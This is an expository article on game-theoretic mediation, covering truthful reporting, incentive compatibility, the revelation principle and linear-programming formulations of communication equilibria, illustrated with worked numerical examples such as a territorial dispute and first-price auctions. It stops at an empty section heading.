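# Truthful reporting to a mediator: when players with private information gain nothing by lying

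## Private types, mediators and what honesty means

In game theory, a mediator is a third party or program, with no stake in the outcome, that collects reports from the players and then follows a rule it announced in advance. Each player reports something only that player knows, such as a firm's costs, a bidder's value for a painting or a country's military strength. Someone who knew all this information could often make everyone better off, for instance by finding a price that suits both buyer and seller or a settlement that prevents a war. But the mediator knows only what the players report, and because the players know the rule, they may see that they would gain by lying. The theory of truthful reporting covers when this happens and how to choose a rule that prevents it.

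Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), traces the subject to an argument about economic systems. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate information scattered across society. In 1972 Leo Hurwicz asked what reason people have to communicate this information honestly, and introduced the concept of incentive compatibility. John Harsanyi had meanwhile worked out how to model games whose players know different things. Using both ideas, economists could analyze how a rule for using people's reports changes the game those people play, and so treat choosing a rule as designing a game.

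### A dispute as a Bayesian game

Two countries claim the same territory, worth 100. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it, and a war destroys a fifth of its value. Each country is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. Equally matched countries can expect 40 each from a war. If a strong country fights a weak one, the strong country can expect 60 and the weak one 20. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) uses this set-up with general quantities, and the numbers here are an example.

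Economists call this a Bayesian game. The players are the two countries. A player's type is whatever it privately knows that affects payoffs, which here is its strength. The prior is the probability distribution over types, and every player knows it. In this example, each country is strong with probability 0.4, independently of the other. The actions are to accept a proposed division or to fight, and war breaks out unless both accept. The payoffs are the amounts just given and depend on both countries' actions and types.

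A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might have, for example "accept half if weak, fight if strong". It must also cover types the player doesn't have, because the opponent can't see the player's type and has to consider every possible type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy does best on average against the other players' strategies, where the average is weighted by the prior.

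A strong country rejects an equal split because it expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from fighting, which is more than half the territory. (If the chance of meeting a strong opponent were a half or more, even strong countries would accept 50 and nobody would need a mediator.) A strong country could ask for a larger share because it is strong, but a weak country would claim to be strong too.

### How mediation proceeds

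*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) sets out the usual order of events. The mediator first commits to a rule. Each player then learns its type and sends the mediator a private report. The mediator applies the rule, which may involve a lottery, and privately recommends an action to each player. Then the players act.

This gives a player two chances to depart from the plan. Honesty means reporting one's true type to the mediator, and obedience means taking the action the mediator recommends. Myerson calls the problem of getting players to be honest adverse selection, and the problem of getting them to be obedient moral hazard. A player can also do both, lying first and then disobeying the resulting recommendation. The mediator's rule is incentive compatible if no player gains by lying, disobeying or both while the others stay honest and obedient. This definition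 applies to a direct mechanism, which asks each player only for a type and returns only an action or an outcome. Real institutions are often more elaborate, but a theorem called the revelation principle lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms.

Honesty is an issue only because the mediator has to ask players for their private information. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, contrasts such a mediator with a device that sends messages but receives none. The device's messages may still reflect the players' types, since some outside factor can affect both. For example, recent weather affects a fisherman's own catch and also gives some indication of how much his competitors have landed. Players need a reason to act on the messages in either case, but when they also supply the information, they need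 a further reason to report it truthfully. An equilibrium that meets both requirements is a communication equilibrium.

For the two countries, consider a mediator with the following rule.

| Reports | Ruling | What war would bring, if the reports are true |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each | 40 each |
| One strong, one weak | 57.5 to the strong, 42.5 to the weak | 60 to the strong, 20 to the weak |
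| Both strong | 50 each with probability 3/8; otherwise the mediator walks out and war follows | 40 each |

If a weak country expects its opponent to be honest and tells the truth itself, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and 42.5 against a strong one, an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 42.5 = 47. If it claims to be strong, it gets 57.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one it risks a war that it would lose badly, and it averages 3/8 × 50 + 5/8 × 20 = 31.25. Lying therefore gives it 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 31.25 = 47, the same as telling the truth. A strong country gets 52 by telling the truth, exactly what it expects from fighting, and would get only 47 by posing as weak. Neither type gains by lying, and when both are honest, war breaks out in one dispute out of ten. By the method of Hörner and colleagues, no rule that keeps both types honest and willing to take part makes war rarer with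 these numbers.

### What a mediator has the power to do

The award of 57.5 works only if someone can enforce it. A strong country that receives 57.5 can infer that its opponent is weak, and war against a weak opponent would bring it 60. An arbitrator with the power of a court can hold the country to the award, but an envoy between sovereign states cannot. Hörner and colleagues still prove that in their model an envoy can make war exactly as rare as an arbitrator can, by choosing proposals that leave a strong country unsure whether its opponent is strong or weak.

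Many mediators, like the envoy, can only recommend. A driver can ignore the route a navigation app suggests, or give the app false information to get a better one. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies such mediators, which can neither pay anyone nor enforce any action. It distinguishes mediators that can verify a player's type from those that cannot. If the mediator can verify types, players can't lie about them, but they may still decline to take part or ignore the recommendation. RealPage is a commercial example, whose software, as Dai and Merotto describe, combined nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend apartment rents.

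A mediator with somewhat more power acts on behalf of players who sign up. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives a small example. Two players each choose *a* or *b*. Player 2 is of type A or type B, and only player 2 knows which. Player 1 does better with *a* if the type is A and with *b* if it is B, while player 2 wants to make the same choice as player 1. Without a mediator, player 1 must choose without knowing the type, and no single choice suits player 1 in both cases. A mediator offers to play for them, choosing *a* for both if player 2 reports A and *b* for both if player 2 reports B. Player 1 then earns 5 in either case. If only player 2 signs up, the mediator picks the action for player 2 that hurts player 1, who then earns at most 3. Signing up is voluntary, but the way the mediator treats players who stay out makes it worthwhile.

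Other mediators, such as arbitrators and auctioneers, impose outcomes or payments. One institution may also hold different powers over different decisions. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) describes a principal, such as the owner of a corporation, who carries out some decisions directly but can only recommend others to managers and employees. Unlike a mediator in the strict sense, the owner has its own interests, but the employees' reasons for honesty take the same form. Enforcement removes the temptation to disobey but not the temptation to lie. For example, a weak country that passes for strong is happy to receive a binding award of 57.5.

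### Commitment and confidentiality

Commitment is the mediator's ability to follow its announced rule even when it would later prefer not to. In the dispute, this is hardest when both countries have reported that they are strong. The rule then requires the mediator to walk out with probability 5/8, even though both countries would accept an equal split of 50, since war offers them only 40. A mediator who wants peace would be tempted to propose that split. But if the countries foresee that the mediator will give in, a weak country can claim strength without risking war. The lie is then worth 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 54.5, against 47 for the truth. To keep weak countries honest, the mediator must therefore sometimes let two strong ones go to war. When Hörner and colleagues take away the arbitrator's ability to walk out, they find no arbitration scheme that the players would agree to join.

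A player must not know what the others have reported before it makes its own report. A weak country that learned of its opponent's weakness would get 50 by telling the truth and 57.5 by lying, so it would lie. Myerson makes the general observation that such knowledge can strengthen incentives to lie, which is why the players should report to the mediator separately. Learning about an opponent through spying or experience can do the same harm as a leak from the mediator. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that, in general, incentive compatibility becomes harder to satisfy as players receive more information about one another.

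The mediator must also keep reports confidential. A country that admits weakness directly to its opponent invites the opponent to demand more than half. If it admits weakness to a discreet mediator instead, the opponent may never find out and may settle for an equal share, so the country has less to lose by admitting weakness. Hörner and colleagues connect this with shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets the disputants separately behind closed doors. Shuttle diplomacy became popular after Henry Kissinger's efforts in the Middle East in the 1970s.

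### Three standards of honesty

The claim that "honesty is the best policy" under some rule can mean several things, depending on what we assume about the other players.

Under the strictest standard, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. In a majority vote between two options, for example, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. A player needs to know only the rule and its own type.

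Honesty can instead be an ex post equilibrium, meaning it is best whatever the others' types are, provided that the others are honest (and, where they also choose actions, obedient). A player therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely the others' types are. The mediator of Ashlagi and colleagues meets this standard but not the stricter one. When player 1 has signed up, player 2 earns 2 by reporting truthfully, and no lie earns more. But if player 1 has stayed out and plays *a*, a truthful report of A leads the mediator to play *b* for player 2, who earns nothing, while a false report of B would have earned 2. The two standards coincide when the mediator alone decides the outcome and no player's payoff depends on another's type, because another player's lie then has the same effect as an honest report from a different type.

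The weakest standard, the Bayesian one, requires that honesty be best on average, given the prior and given that the others are honest and obedient. A player therefore needs to trust the others and know the odds. The rule for the two countries meets only this standard. A weak country that claims to be strong gains 7.5 against a weak opponent and loses 11.25 against a strong one. The opponent is weak with probability 0.6 and strong with probability 0.4, so the average gain is zero. If the probability of a strong opponent were 0.3 instead of the 0.4 the mediator assumed, the same lie would bring an average gain of nearly 2.

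An ex post equilibrium doesn't have this weakness because, as Ashlagi and colleagues note, it is a Bayesian equilibrium for every possible prior. Kearns and colleagues ask for approximate honesty of the ex post kind for the same reason: their mediator needs no prior, whereas the earlier theory of communication equilibrium relied on one. The stricter standard leaves fewer rules to choose from, since honesty has to be in a player's interest in every case, and gains in one case can't make up for losses in another.

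### Honesty when the mediator ignores the reports

A mediator can trivially meet even the strictest standard by making the same recommendations whatever the players report, since no player then has a reason to lie. For example, the mediator can always ignore the reports and recommend what the players would have done without a mediator. Dai and Merotto therefore count communication as informative only when it leads to an outcome different from the one without communication. The hard question is whether players still report honestly when their reports affect the outcome.

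A sale that Myerson analyses shows the conflict. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, each with equal probability. A natural rule is to trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's, at the price halfway between them. If everyone were honest, three in four possible pairings would end in a sale. But a seller with a value of 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming a value of 80, because the claim raises the price to 90 when the buyer's value is 100. If the mediator instead ignores the seller's report and arranges a sale at 90 whenever the buyer reports 100, the seller gains nothing by lying, and a buyer with a value of 100 tells the truth to earn a profit of 10. However, only half of the possible pairings then end in a sale, because the mediator can no longer tell when a seller would accept less.

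Between these extremes, Myerson finds a rule that uses both reports and gives neither trader a reason to lie. When exactly one of the two is eager to trade, the rule gives up one sale in six, and no honest rule loses fewer beneficial sales. In some other games, no such compromise exists. Dai and Merotto study firms that compete on price and privately know their own costs. They prove, for a standard model with linear demand, that honest reports can never change the prices the firms would have set without communicating.

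## Turning any mechanism into one that asks for the truth

The revelation principle states that whatever an equilibrium of any mechanism achieves, an honest equilibrium of some direct mechanism also achieves. In a direct mechanism, players only report their types. People who bargain rarely tell anyone what the object is worth to them. They haggle, make sealed offers, or walk away and hope the other side calls them back. The theorem covers these procedures too, so a designer who studies only direct mechanisms won't miss one that does better than the best honest rule. The proof shows how to build the direct mechanism, and the construction is easiest to follow in an auction.

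### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the object and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders have independent values for the object, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder who bids their full value makes no profit from winning, while a lower bid leaves some profit but wins less often.

In equilibrium, each bidder bids half their value. To check this, suppose the rival does so. The rival's bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* expects a profit of 2*b* × (*v* − *b*), which is largest when *b* is half *v*. With a value of 0.8, the best bid is 0.4. It wins with probability 0.8 and earns 0.4 if it wins, for an expected profit of 0.32.

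Suppose first that a mediator asks for the bidder's value and bids exactly that amount. If the rival still bids half, a bidder with value 0.8 who reports it honestly always wins, pays 0.8 and earns 0. Reporting 0.4 instead earns 0.32 on average, as before. Reporting 0.4 is still better than honesty if the rival reports honestly to the same mediator, because it wins with probability 0.4 and earns 0.16 on average. Bidders therefore still understate their values, but to the mediator instead of the auctioneer.

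Suppose instead that the mediator bids half of whatever each bidder reports. If the rival is honest, a bidder with a value of 0.8 faces these choices:

| Report | Mediator's bid | Chance of winning | Profit from winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

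Reporting the true value is now the bidder's best choice, and it earns exactly what strategic bidding earned without the mediator. A report of 0.4 does badly because the bidder has already halved the true value and the mediator halves it again. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe the arrangement as a pact in which the bidder promises to reveal the true value and the mediator promises to bid as the bidder would have done in equilibrium. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024), a paper on the fees that blockchain users pay, likens the mediator to a "strategizing service".

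The seller expects to earn one third whether bidders are honest or strategic, because the higher of the two values averages two thirds and the winner pays half of it. The mediator must commit to this pricing rule, since it must still charge 0.4 after learning that the winner would have paid almost 0.8.

### The theorem for mechanisms that impose an outcome

The same construction works for any mechanism in which players send messages and a rule turns the messages into an outcome. The messages may be bids, votes, offers, or "yes" and "no". Given an equilibrium, let *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) be the message that player *i* sends when of type *t*ᵢ, and let *h* be the rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, builds the direct mechanism as follows.

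1. Each player privately reports a type.
2. The mediator works out the message that a player of the reported type would have sent in the old equilibrium.
3. The mediator applies the old rule to these messages.
4. The mediator carries out the outcome.

The new rule is *h*\*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *h*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ)). If everyone is honest, each combination of types leads to the same outcome as before. If a player of some type chose a message at random in the old equilibrium, the mediator picks that player's message at random with the same probabilities.

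It remains to show that honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose that all the other players are honest, so that the mediator sends exactly the messages they would have sent themselves. Player *i*, whose true type is *t*ᵢ, considers reporting some other type *t*ᵢ′. The mediator would then send *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ′) on the player's behalf. But the player could have sent that message in the old mechanism, and chose not to. In an equilibrium, no available message does better on average than the one the player sends:

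E[*u*ᵢ(*h*(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)), *t*)] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*h*(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ′), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)), *t*)]

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, *t* is the full list of types, the subscript −*i* stands for all the other players, and E is the average over their types, given *t*ᵢ. The left side is player *i*'s expected payoff from honesty in the new mechanism, and the right side is the expected payoff from the lie. A profitable lie to the mediator would therefore have been a profitable deviation in the old mechanism, which an equilibrium rules out.

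The direct mechanism often gives players fewer ways to deviate than the original mechanism. In the original auction, a bidder could bid 0.7, although no type does so in equilibrium. When the mediator halves reports, no permitted report leads to a bid above 0.5. The proof only has to consider the remaining deviations, in which one type imitates another.

Players don't necessarily report their types in the old mechanism. If a seller offers an object at a fixed price of 0.5, the buyer just accepts or refuses. In the direct version, the buyer reports a value and buys the object at 0.5 if the report is at least that high. No buyer has a reason to lie, since the report can't change the price. But the buyer now has to reveal an exact value instead of only accepting or refusing.

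How strong the new mechanism's honesty is depends on the old equilibrium. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) prove two versions of the theorem in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. If every type had a dominant strategy in the old mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy in the new one. If the old strategies formed only a Bayesian equilibrium, honesty meets only the Bayesian standard, as it does in the auction. Against a rival who always reports 0.9, for whom the mediator bids 0.45, a bidder with a value of 0.8 loses by telling the truth. A false report of 0.95 would win at a price of 0.475 and earn 0.325. (Honesty is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.)

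### When players also choose actions

In 1982 Myerson extended the theorem to settings where agents have private information and also make private decisions (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022, *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*). Players in the original mechanism may now disobey as well as lie. For any equilibrium of any such mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honesty and obedience form an equilibrium and each combination of types leads to the same actions as before. Every outcome that players can reach with a mediator's help is therefore a communication equilibrium.

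Suppose a dispatcher asks truck drivers how long they need for loading and then tells each of them when to leave. In one equilibrium, every driver adds 20 minutes to the loading time and leaves 20 minutes later than told. A driver who needs 40 minutes says 60, is told to leave at 9:00 and leaves at 9:20. A new dispatcher can get the same result from honest and obedient drivers by making both adjustments for them. When the driver reports 40 minutes, the new dispatcher changes it to 60, finds 9:00 in the old timetable, adds the usual 20-minute delay and recommends 9:20.

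In general, the mediator collects the players' true types and computes the reports they would have sent, truthful or not. It then applies the old mechanism to those reports, computes what each player would have done on receiving the result, and recommends that action. Because the mediator already accounts for any lying or disobeying the players would have done, they no longer need to do either.

The proof must also rule out double deviations, in which a player lies to the mediator and then disobeys the resulting recommendation. Suppose a driver who needs 40 minutes reports 50 and plans to leave ten minutes after whatever time the new dispatcher recommends. Under the old dispatcher, this driver could have said 70, as a driver who needs 50 minutes does, and then left half an hour after the time in the reply. Both plans produce the same departure time and the other drivers behave the same way,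 so if the plan were profitable now, it would have been profitable under the old dispatcher. The argument also covers lying alone and disobeying alone, because each is a double deviation with one half left out.

Replacing the old messages with bare recommendations can't give drivers a new reason to disobey. The old dispatcher may have sent every driver the whole timetable, which a driver could search for a chance to gain by leaving early. The new one tells each driver only their own departure time. A driver who knows only that time can do nothing that they couldn't have done knowing the whole timetable.

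### Searching only among honest mechanisms

Without the theorem, a designer looking for the best mechanism would have to consider every possible language, order of speaking and rule for responding. Gerardi (2002) explains in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that players can exchange messages in infinitely many ways, but a finite list of linear inequalities describes everything they can achieve. These inequalities are the conditions for honesty and obedience. They are linear because a direct mechanism is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of actions after each combination of reports, and a player's expected payoff is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Finding the mechanism that maximizes one player's expected payoff, or a weighted sum of all the players' expected payoffs, is then a linear program, a kind of problem that computers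 solve routinely.

The revelation principle also makes negative findings far more general. In the sale that Myerson analyses, the best honest rule misses a worthwhile sale in one meeting out of twelve. On its own, this result covers only mediators who ask traders for their values, but the principle extends it to every way of bargaining. Whether the traders make sealed offers, take turns or hire agents, no equilibrium misses fewer sales on average, as long as neither trader has to accept a loss. For the same reason, the two countries in the territorial dispute can't bring the risk of war below one in ten by choosing a different format for their talks.

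Findings like these changed how economists judge institutions. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that private information prevents full efficiency in a standard exchange economy if honesty must be a dominant strategy and nobody may lose by taking part. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the revelation principle helped economists extend this result to Bayesian equilibrium. Economists now often ask whether a mechanism is incentive efficient, meaning that it maximizes some weighted sum of the players' expected payoffs among all incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. A bargaining procedure may meet this standard even if it misses some worthwhile sales.

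Once the search has found the best direct mechanism, the researcher can translate it back into a more realistic one, according to the Academy. If the best choice were the mediator who halves reports, for example, the seller could hold a first-price auction instead.

The theorem assumes that a reliable and impartial mediator is available. Gerardi notes that a machine could do the job, but someone impartial would have to program it, since each player would program it in their own interest. He also proves that in many games the players don't need a mediator. If there are at least five players and some technical conditions hold, they can achieve by talking among themselves everything they could achieve through a mediator.

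### What the theorem leaves to the designer

Under the revelation principle, players gain nothing by lying in the new mechanism, but the designer must know the old mechanism's equilibrium to build it. Incentives in the old mechanism don't change, so bidders in a first-price auction still gain by bidding less than their values, even if they know the theorem.

That can be a lot to know. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) points out that the rules of a first-price auction treat a given bid the same way whatever the prior, whereas the direct version generally changes with it. Suppose that high values are more common, as when each bidder's value is the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Each bidder then bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium. If the mediator goes on bidding half of each report, a bidder with a value of 0.8 expects to gain 0.256 by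 reporting honestly and 0.30 by reporting 1, so lying is profitable again. In the ordinary auction, bidders need the prior to work out their bids, though the auctioneer can run the auction without it. The direct mechanism leaves that calculation to the mediator. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a planner could establish a common prior by publishing how often each type has occurred in the past.

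The theorem applies only to outcomes that some equilibrium of some mechanism already achieves, so it does not make every goal attainable. Designers often use it to rule goals out, because if no incentive-compatible direct mechanism reaches a goal, no other mechanism can reach it in equilibrium.

The theorem also guarantees only that an honest equilibrium exists, so players may settle on a different one. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that the direct version may have untruthful equilibria with outcomes that the original mechanism never produced. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that a designer can be sure of losing nothing by switching to direct mechanisms only if she assumes the players will choose the equilibrium she likes best.

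### From voting to repeated communication

The first version of the principle came from the study of voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) set out to prove that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role sometimes gives a voter reason to misrepresent their preferences. He proved a more general result that covers procedures in which people may send any kind of message, not just a ranking of the candidates. If such a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and always gives everyone a dominant strategy, one person dictates the outcome. Gibbard's proof, as described in Vlek's lecture slides on the paper, turns an arbitrary procedure into a voting scheme by replacing each ranking with the dominant strategy of a voter who holds it. This is the auction mediator's construction applied to dominant strategies.

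Several economists independently extended the idea to Bayesian equilibrium in the late 1970s. Myerson names Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin; Harris and Townsend; Holmström; Rosenthal; and himself. He also credits Gibbard's work and Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated strategies. Myerson's version circulated in July 1977 as a working paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, and appeared in a journal in 1979. His 1982 paper combined adverse selection and moral hazard in the form that requires both honesty and obedience.

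In all these versions, players report once and then act at most once. In 1986 Françoise Forges showed that the principle also holds for Nash equilibrium in multistage games, where players learn, report and act over several periods. But a Nash equilibrium may rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out. In *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) excluded such threats by requiring players to act rationally even after events that should never occur in equilibrium. They found that the principle then fails in some multistage games but still holds in several important classes of them.

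## Writing down the honesty conditions and checking them

By the revelation principle, a designer need only consider mechanisms in which players report their types and the mediator recommends actions. To check whether a player will report honestly and obey the recommendation, the designer compares the payoff from doing so with the payoff from each possible deviation.

### The inequality

Suppose each player has a finite number of possible types and actions. The mediator's plan is a table of probabilities, where μ(*a* | *t*) is the probability of recommending the list of actions *a* after receiving the list of reports *t*. The plan gives a communication equilibrium if

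Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) μ(*a* | *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*a*, *t*) ≥ Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) μ(*a* | *t*ᵢ′, *t*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ((δᵢ(*a*ᵢ), *a*₋ᵢ), *t*)

for every player *i*, every true type *t*ᵢ, every report *t*ᵢ′ and every replacement rule δᵢ. Both sums run over all the types *t*₋ᵢ that the other players might have and all the lists of actions *a* that the mediator might recommend.

The left side is player *i*'s expected payoff from honesty and obedience. The term *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) is the probability, calculated from the prior, that the others have types *t*₋ᵢ when player *i* has type *t*ᵢ. The payoff *u*ᵢ depends on everyone's actions and true types. The right side is the player's expected payoff from reporting *t*ᵢ′ and then following δᵢ, a rule that specifies which action the player takes after each possible recommendation. For example, a driver might always leave ten minutes later than the dispatcher recommends.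 The other players still report honestly and take their recommended actions *a*₋ᵢ.

The false report appears only inside μ, because a lie changes what the mediator recommends but not what the player wants. Dai and Merotto write the right side as *U*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ; *t*ᵢ′, δᵢ) to keep the true type separate from the reported one. If the report is true, the inequality tests only obedience. If δᵢ leaves every recommendation unchanged, it tests only honesty, which is all that matters when an arbitrator imposes the outcome. The remaining cases are double deviations, in which the player both lies and disobeys. A player with two types and three actions has 27 replacement rules and so faces 108 inequalities, 52 of which concern double deviations.

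### Finding the best plan

The best plan is the solution to a linear program, because the inequalities multiply the unknown probabilities μ only by known numbers from the prior and the payoffs. Its other constraints are that no probability is negative and that the probabilities for each list of reports sum to one.

A small case can be solved by hand. If every player has only one possible type, nobody has anything to report and only the obedience conditions remain. They define a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Aumann. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, adapts one of Aumann's examples, in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

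| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Down–Left gives the highest total payoff, but either player could gain 1 by switching. Suppose the mediator picks a pair of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. When player 1 is told "Down", switching to Up gains 1 if player 2 was told "Left" and loses 1 if player 2 was told "Right". Player 1 therefore obeys only if Down–Right is at least as likely as Down–Left. Likewise, player 2 obeys "Left" only if Up–Left is at least as likely as Down–Left. Down–Left can therefore have a probability of at most one third. The best plan picks each of these three pairs with probability one third, which gives each player an expected payoff of 3.33. Tossing a coin to choose between Up–Left and Down–Right would give each of them only 3.

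### How large the program grows

If *n* players each have *k* types and *m* actions, the plan contains *k*ⁿ × *m*ⁿ probabilities. For two players, each with three types and ten actions, that is 900, which a computer handles easily. The replacement rules are a bigger problem, because ten actions allow ten billion of them, and each rule adds an inequality for every combination of true type and report.

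The designer can avoid listing whole rules by finding the best reply to each recommendation separately, because what a player does after one recommendation doesn't affect what the player earns after another. For every true type, report and recommendation, the designer adds an auxiliary variable and requires it to be at least as large as the payoff from each possible reply. The payoff from honesty and obedience must then be at least the sum of these variables over the recommendations. With ten actions, this takes 101 inequalities instead of ten billion for each combination of true type and report.

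*Online Information Acquisition* (2023) uses auxiliary variables in the same way for agents who gather information for pay. Each agent receives a recommended action, then observes a signal and reports it. With three actions and three signals, an agent has 531,441 plans for disobeying and misreporting, but 27 auxiliary variables are enough to rule out a gain from any of them.

The program is even smaller with a single agent. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates Myerson's 1982 program for a principal who makes a move and recommends an action to one agent. The agent sees the principal's move, so the designer can work out the agent's best reply in advance and needs only one inequality for each combination of true type and report. This doesn't work with several players, because each player also learns something from their recommendation about what the others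 will do, and what they learn depends on the plan the designer is still looking for. Gan and colleagues also let the principal choose from a continuous range of strategies, but they prove that the principal needs at most one for each combination of agent type and recommended action, which keeps the problem finite.

If the players' actions vary continuously, as prices do, there are infinitely many possible replacement rules. Dai and Merotto avoid listing them by studying games with quadratic payoffs. In these games, a player's expected payoff from reporting falsely and then responding as well as possible depends only on the average action the report brings about from the others and on how much the mediator's recommendations vary after it. That variation measures how much the player learns about the others' actions. A designer can compare reports on these two numbers without considering the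 replacement rules.

Adding players makes the program grow fast. Ten players with two types and two actions each require over a million probabilities. But a table of the game's payoffs needs an entry for each of the same combinations, so the program's size stays proportional to the size of the game's description.

### Games with many moves

In many games the players learn, report and act repeatedly, as drivers for a ridesharing company do. An early lie can then set up a later one, and the number of possible deviations multiplies with every move. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) prove that a computer can still find the best communication equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

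Their construction leaves out two large groups of cases. The first is cases in which two players have deviated, which need no instructions because an equilibrium only requires that no single player gains by deviating while the others follow the plan. The second is cases in which a player's report contradicts that player's earlier reports. The mediator can treat such a report as silence, since the contradiction shows that the player lied. The resulting linear program grows in proportion to the product of the number of players, the number of positions in the game, and the number of sequences of information and action that players can go through. Doubling the size of the game roughly quadruples the program. The program can still be too large to solve in practice. In one test game with 19,116 possible endings, some versions ran out of memory with 64 gigabytes available.

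Finding the best equilibrium becomes NP-hard in general if the mediator cannot receive messages, or forgets what one player has said when advising another, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difficulty to the mediator's poor memory. They argue that many applications where economists and computer scientists look for correlated equilibria, such as ridesharing, should use communication equilibria instead, because a real coordinator would remember what people reported.

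All these methods assume that the designer has the plan as an explicit table. Checking a plan can be much harder when it is implicit in the code of a program that acts for a player.

### Why honesty and obedience need a joint check

A plan can fail even if no obedient player gains by lying and no honest player gains by disobeying. Suppose player 2 has seen a fair coin land and doesn't care what player 1 does. Player 1 hasn't seen the coin and can call heads, call tails or play safe. Player 1 is either a matcher, who wants to call the side that came up, or a mismatcher, who wants to call the opposite side. Either type gets 1 for the call it wants, 0 for the other call and 0.6 for playing safe.

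The mediator asks player 2 for the result and player 1 for their type. If player 1 reports being a matcher, the mediator recommends calling the side that came up. If player 1 reports being a mismatcher, the mediator recommends playing safe. A matcher who follows this plan always earns 1 and cannot do better. A mismatcher has four options:

| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports truthfully** | Plays safe: 0.6 | Guesses: 0.5 |
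| **Claims to be a matcher** | Calls the side that came up: 0 | Calls the opposite side: 1 |

The mismatcher's payoff falls by 0.6 if it only lies and by 0.1 if it only disobeys, but rises by 0.4 if it does both. Lying gets it a recommendation that would be very bad to follow but reveals how the coin landed. In the inequality, δᵢ is the rule "call the opposite of whatever the mediator recommends", and the condition becomes 0.6 ≥ 1, which is false.

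The designer can repair the plan by telling players who report being mismatchers to call the opposite side. Both types then earn 1, the most anyone can earn in this game, so neither has a reason to deviate.

Making the advice to matchers less reliable would not fix the original plan. If the recommended call is right for a matcher with probability *q*, a mismatcher can also earn *q* by claiming to be a matcher and reversing the call. Mismatchers who are told to play safe therefore have no reason to lie only if *q* is at most 0.6, but then the advice is worth no more to a matcher than playing safe. So the mediator can help matchers only if it helps mismatchers just as much.

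### Reports that cannot both be true

Lies can also produce combinations of reports that honest players would never send. A designer who specifies the plan only for possible combinations of types will leave these out. Milchtaich gives an example, taken from Gerardi, with two informants and a third player who acts on what they report. Each informant is of type A or B. They are never both of type B, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The third player wants action 1 when both informants are of type A and is content with action 2 when one of them is of type B, and the mediator recommends accordingly.

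When both informants are of type A, action 1 gives each of them −1 and action 2 would give each of them 1. The other informant is equally likely to be of type A or type B, so an honest informant of type A gets −1 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0. An informant of type A who claims to be of type B gets 1 if the other is of type A. If the other is of type B, the mediator receives two reports of B and knows that someone has lied, but not who.

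The mediator then has two possible punishments. Action 3 gives informant 1 a payoff of −3 if informant 1 is the liar, but it gives informant 2 a payoff of 1 if informant 2 is. Action 4 reverses these payoffs. If the mediator recommends action 3 with probability *r* and action 4 otherwise, lying brings informant 1 an average of 1 − 2*r* and informant 2 an average of 2*r* − 1. Both averages are at most 0 only if *r* is one half. The mediator must therefore choose the punishment by a fair lottery, even though the lottery never takes place if the informants are honest.

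### Auditing a peace plan

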